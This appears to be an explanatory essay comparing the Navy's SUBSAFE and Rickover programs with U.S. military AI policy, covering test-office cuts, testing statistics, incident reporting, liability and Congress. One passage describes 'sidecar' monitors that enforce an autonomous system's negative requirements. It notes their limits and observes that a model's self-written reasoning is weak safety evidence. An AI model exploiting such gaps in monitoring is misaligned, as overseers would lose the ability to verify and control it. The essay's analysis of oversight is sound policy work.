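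Even the loss of an unmanned undersea vehicle may reveal little. These vehicles often work beyond reliable contact with people, according to *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (Fasano and Silva, 2026), a thesis by two Navy submarine specialists. If one failed to return, there would be no survivors to interview and no bereaved families to demand an inquiry.

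Outsiders mostly learn of AI failures from the press. The OECD's incident monitor uses news articles, so a classified failure that no journalist discovers would not appear there. One of its entries, *US Launches AI Acceleration Strategy for Military Dominance* (2026), covers Hegseth's strategy because of the harm it might cause. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that corporate secrecy hides how developers build the models and military classification hides how armed forces use them. The Thresher inquiry was secret too, but the loss itself was public, and a congressional committee could question the admirals.

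Governments could require better reporting. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of what scholars borrow from nuclear policy, reports that researchers have studied accident reporting and investigation in nuclear power and aviation to design similar systems for AI, including for near misses. Governments could adopt a reporting duty like Portsmouth's, which gives a yard 24 hours to warn others of an error, without waiting for a disaster like a sinking.

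Waiting for a visible disaster is also a poor plan if the disaster could be very large. *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares AI executives to Stockton Rush, who died in 2023 when his submersible Titan imploded. Titan had a system that measured strain on the hull, but Rush did not know how to read its warnings. The website argues that advanced AI puts the whole human species at risk. That argument concerns far more powerful systems than a cell tower algorithm, but it does show that the Navy could learn from the loss of Thresher only because the rest of the Navy survived.

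### Who bears the loss

*Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief by a former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, describes a scene from the film *The Hunt for Red October* in which a Soviet captain switches off the safety features on his torpedoes to gain an edge, and one turns back and destroys his own submarine. A military that expects accidents like this from AI has the same reason to be careful as the submarine force did.

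The Gaza algorithm's mistakes, in contrast, mainly harmed civilians on the other side. In the earlier invented example, the navy would lose 100 from an accident and 4 from each month of delay, and it did three months of safety work, which cut the risk to 5 percent. Suppose the armed force itself bore only 30 of the 100. The first month of work would still avoid a loss of 6, but the second would avoid only 3, less than the 4 lost to delay, so the force would stop after one month and accept a 20 percent risk. This would happen even without a rival, and competition would make it worse by increasing the loss from delay.

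Liability law can make whoever caused a loss bear some of it. The review of nuclear analogies finds that scholars have looked to nuclear liability law for ways to handle large-scale harm from AI. Liability would probably work better for civilian AI than for weapons, because American law bars most claims over combat.

Khlaaf and Myers West want society to set the limit directly. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis during the Cold War. Starr distinguished how large a risk is, which engineers can answer, from how much risk is acceptable, which he thought a democracy should decide. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about one death a year per 10,000 people, similar to the risks of everyday life. Governments have not agreed on such a limit for AI, and Khlaaf and Myers West object that the companies selling the systems are setting it instead.

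### What inspectors could certify

SUBSAFE inspectors can compare a pipe with a drawing, and software engineers traditionally check a program against a written specification of what it should do in each situation. *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022) explains why this is difficult with AI. The specification is often only implicit in the examples from which the system learned, and no practical set of examples covers everything that can happen. Inspectors checking a model that has learned to recognize hostile vehicles, for example, have no equivalent of the pipe drawing.

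Testing can fill part of the gap, but demanding standards require a great many tests. Khlaaf and Myers West illustrate established practice with safety integrity levels, which set the allowed chance that a safety function fails when it is needed. By the usual rule of thumb, an engineer who wants 95 percent confidence needs about three divided by that chance in trials, without a single failure:

| Safety integrity level | Highest allowed chance of failure | Trials needed, with no failures | Trials per day if the model changes every 30 days |
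|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30 | 1 |
| 2 | 1% | 300 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3,000 | 100 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 30,000 | 1,000 |

A simulator can easily run 1,000 trials a day, while a field exercise might run ten. But simulated trials count as evidence only if they resemble the war the system will fight in. At the pace Hegseth wants, realistic testing could therefore support only a modest claim about each version before the next one arrived. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) also concludes that testing is not enough on its own.

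Fasano and Silva suggest a way to certify a smaller part of the system. They distinguish positive requirements, which define what a system must do, from "negative requirements", which define what it must never do. In their design, the AI that plans the mission runs in one software container, and a separate "sidecar" container enforces the negative requirements. Developers can replace the mission software as often as they like, but they must check each new version against the same limits. For an undersea vehicle, a limit might be never to leave an assigned area or never to fire without a valid authorization. The Virginia-class rule that software must never take control of the submarine from its crew is also a negative requirement.

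This is close to a certification boundary. The parts of SUBSAFE might carry over roughly as follows:

| SUBSAFE | Possible equivalent for an autonomous vehicle | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Certification boundary around the hull, seawater pipes and recovery equipment | A boundary around the sidecar, the sensors it reads and the controls it can cut off | The mission software's judgment stays outside |
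| Signed records of material, welds and tests | Signed records of the exact software version, the tests and the results | Tests sample a model's behavior, while an X-ray examines the weld itself |
| Re-entry control after each repair | A new check after each update | Testers may have only weeks |
| Emergency blow | A safe state, such as surfacing or handing control to a person | Stopping may be dangerous in a fight |

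The sidecar can enforce only what it can measure. Limits on depth and position are easy to enforce, but a rule against attacking civilians is much harder, because the sidecar would need to recognize civilians, and that would probably take another learned model with the same problems. The design is promising but has no safety record yet. Fasano and Silva worked from published literature and cases and applied their framework on paper to a representative undersea program, without testing any algorithm.

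If a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, its developer might offer that text as evidence that the model is safe. The text would have the same flaw as the forged steel tests at Bradken, because the party being inspected writes it.

A sidecar also suits a vehicle with one job better than it suits a general-purpose model, because the wider a system's job, the harder it is to list everything it must never do. Hegseth wants the most advanced models throughout the armed forces, with AI agents helping with everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes.

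### Old standards or new ones

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that the armed forces should apply the safety standards they already have. American engineers developed strict methods for nuclear systems during an arms race with the Soviet Union, they write, so a race is no excuse for abandoning them. They accuse AI companies and "AI safety" organizations of changing the meaning of established safety terms. A safety case, for example, is traditionally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting. They say Google DeepMind's framework uses safety cases to set targets rather than to show that a system meets them.

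The paper's best evidence concerns tests of general ability. Aviation authorities certify each aircraft design against requirements for its type, not "vehicles" in general. According to the paper, Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group that studied generative AI, instead chose to evaluate broad capabilities, and its work ended with a new unit for rapid experiments. A high score on general puzzles is weak evidence of how often a model will misidentify targets in a particular place. This criticism still applies as models improve, because a more capable model's failure rate in a new job is also unknown.

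The paper's history is more selective. The Soviet Union was in the same race, and its submarines had unreliable emergency cooling for decades, while the United States built Thresher in a hurry. The Cold War shows that a competitor can keep a strict standard, but it does not show that competitors usually do. The paper also blames technologists for most of the erosion, but the Pentagon's own leadership ordered the main changes of 2025 and 2026.

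Others answer that AI is too general for product certification. Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes that regulation of the most advanced AI should often focus more on the developer's procedures and activities than on each model's properties. Such rules might apply to companies that spend more than a certain amount on research or computing. They could cover dangers that no test of a model would find, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which Britain's nuclear regulator published, lists behavior learned from data, a different life cycle and unexpected behaviors among the obstacles to assuring AI.

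The generality objection is strong for a chatbot that millions of people use for unrelated tasks, but weaker for a weapon, because a military must decide what the weapon is for. The Cipher Brief article recommends approving AI models separately for each use and giving critical work to narrow tools tested for it. It argues that the standard already exists in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, which requires rigorous verification and realistic testing. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) also sets requirements for quality, safety and assurance throughout a system's life.

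SUBSAFE auditors examine each submarine and, separately, the organizations that build and repair it. Military AI could have both kinds of audit, but auditing the system itself requires someone to write down what it must do. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, an online essay about AI that would match or exceed human abilities, quotes OpenAI's Joshua Achiam, who called the wholesale rejection of other fields' safety practices one of the "dumbest mistakes" a group of smart people had made. The essay adds that almost nobody working on alignment says the field must write a specification.

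### The Pentagon's test office

The Pentagon's nearest equivalent to the SUBSAFE office for weapons in general is the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees tests of whether weapons work in realistic conditions. It has always been weaker than SUBSAFE because it reports on weapons, but the military does not need its approval to use them.

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff and drop functions that the law did not require. He wrote in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that an internal review had found redundant work that affected the department's ability to field the best systems quickly. The order reduced the staff from 94 people to 46, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025).

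Hegseth expected the staff cuts to save $300 million a year (Bloomberg Government, *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office*, 2025). In October two Democrats, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, called the cuts "dangerous" and said they put oversight of about $74.5 billion at risk (Bloomberg Government, *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office*, 2025). The expected saving is 0.4 percent of that sum. A letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (August 2026) cites a news report that the Pentagon was also cutting the test office's budget by 80 percent.

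*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, examines the effects of the staff cuts. The office had 173 weapons programs on its list in 2025, nearly four per person after the cuts, compared with fewer than two per person had the old staff remained. Staff who assess individual programs told GAO that they had received more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both, and that they thought this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortfalls. They also worried that the services could use a faster purchasing route to avoid some tests. A halt to one support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months.

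GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes, and it reported no case of a faulty weapon getting through. Its evidence about the danger comes from employees whose workload had grown. The cuts also affected all weapons, not AI in particular. Even so, the Pentagon was reducing independent checks just before it told the whole department to put AI into use faster. The Navy, by contrast, made its SUBSAFE auditors more independent in the 1980s, when Soviet submarines were becoming quieter.

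Hegseth's strategy reverses the burden of proof for data requests. Under SUBSAFE, a program manager who wants a submarine to sail must produce evidence that it is safe. Under the strategy, an official who refuses a request for data from the department's AI office must justify the refusal within seven days. The strategy also requires new AI contracts to permit "any lawful use", which limits a supplier's power to refuse a military use it considers unsafe. The democratic argument for that rule is reasonable, since voters can remove a government but not a company's managers, but the rule makes independent checks inside the government more important.

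The government does sometimes block releases of civilian AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a campaign group, wrote in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases of the most advanced models without specifying its criteria. Under SUBSAFE, everyone knows the requirements beforehand, so builders can prepare the evidence as they work, which keeps delays short. AI developers cannot do this if they do not know the criteria.

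### Rickover as a model for speed

Writers who want to apply the submarine force's methods to AI usually choose Rickover's program over SUBSAFE, often because they want to move faster. In *Who is the Admiral Rickover of Naval Artificial Intelligence?* (War on the Rocks), Connor McLemore, a naval aviator, and Eric Jimenez, a nuclear submarine officer, point out that the Navy had a nuclear submarine at sea less than eight years after it first set the requirement. They call for an AI organization with a determined leader who answers to the chief of naval operations and can work across the Navy.

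McLemore and Jimenez do include safeguards. They want operators trained not to trust algorithms blindly, and systems overseen by accountable military personnel instead of the companies that build them. They warn that shutting down an AI system in a confused situation may prevent accidental deaths but may not be the safest choice in a fight. A reactor shutdown posed the same problem on Thresher.

*Delivering Advanced Unmanned Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence for Naval Superiority* (Calfee, 2021) draws on interviews with more than 145 experts. Calfee, a Navy captain, recommends an Autonomy Project Office modeled partly on the nuclear reactor program, and he lists risk aversion among the obstacles it should overcome. The office would have authority over funding, prototypes and testing, so the people who judge the tests would work under the person responsible for moving quickly.

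Rickover also combined speed and safety in one job, but he had the backing of the Atomic Energy Commission as well as the Navy. McLemore and Jimenez saw the need for an outside source of authority and suggested the Pentagon's new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The Pentagon has since merged that center into its Chief Digital and AI Office, which Hegseth's strategy puts in charge of speeding up deployment. An AI Rickover would therefore lack the kind of independent backing that the commission gave.

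### Government evaluators and Congress

Congress was also considering many measures for outside checks on AI developers in August 2026, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. Three states had already enacted laws on safety frameworks for the most advanced AI, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a blueprint for federal legislation.

Congress could put government evaluators inside AI companies, as the Navy put supervisors, and Rickover his own representatives, in private shipyards. They could watch a model while its developer is still building it, when changes cost least. The online essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* argues for this kind of supervision, drawing on experience in nuclear power and especially finance. It also considers the main danger, that supervisors may come to share the company's point of view. Rickover's representatives had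 some protection against this because they reported to him, not the yard.

Civilian supervision of commercial AI could make military AI safer, since Hegseth wants the armed forces to use the latest commercial models. But a civilian regulator would not command the armed forces, and a model that is safe enough to sell to the public may still be unfit to choose targets. The Atomic Energy Commission was more useful to Rickover because its authority extended to the Navy's own ships.

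Congress already has more direct power over the Pentagon. It created the test office, and a Senate committee asked GAO to review the cuts. GAO raised questions that Congress could settle by law, including whether the office needs an explicit duty to oversee classified programs and programs on the faster purchasing route. By June 2026 the test office was studying its own workload in response to congressional inquiries. Unlike the Thresher hearings, GAO's review began before any known disaster.

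### Luck and design

Some of the conditions behind SUBSAFE came about by luck. The loss of Thresher happened to draw attention to pipes, valves and air systems, which inspectors could check. Flooding suited certification because seawater pressure at any given depth is known and constant. The people who died were the Navy's own, and the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union. Military AI has no single hazard like flooding, and its victims may be foreign civilians.

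Governments could create other conditions deliberately:

| Condition | How it arose for submarines | How a government could create it for military AI |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people learn about | Thresher sank with a rescue ship overhead | Require reports of accidents and near misses, with access for congressional committees to classified ones |
| Loss that falls on those responsible | The Navy lost its own crew and ship | Set limits on acceptable harm to others, and make officials answer for exceeding them |
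| A narrow, checkable standard | The physics of flooding, then Navy engineers' rules | Write negative requirements for each use and check them after every update |
| An office able to refuse | The Navy's decision, and Rickover's two jobs | Give a testing office a veto in law |
| Questions from outside | A committee that Congress had created in 1946 | Give a permanent committee technical staff and access |

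The standard is the hardest of these to build, because engineers do not yet know how to write checkable rules for everything a learned model might do wrong. The other changes mainly need political will, and they would last longer in law than in departmental policy. Hegseth's 2025 order removed non-statutory duties, and his 2026 board can waive non-statutory requirements. Directive 3000.09 is a departmental policy. SUBSAFE also began as the Navy's own program, so a similar AI program could be exposed to such a waiver. Congress protected Naval Reactors from the same risk in 1984 by writing its director's powers into law.

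Strict safety standards may not require a disaster first. Rickover set them for naval reactors from the start, before any American submarine had suffered a reactor accident. He was unusually lucky to survive his promotion boards, but part of his authority came from a commission that Congress had created, and Congress could create a similar body for military AI.
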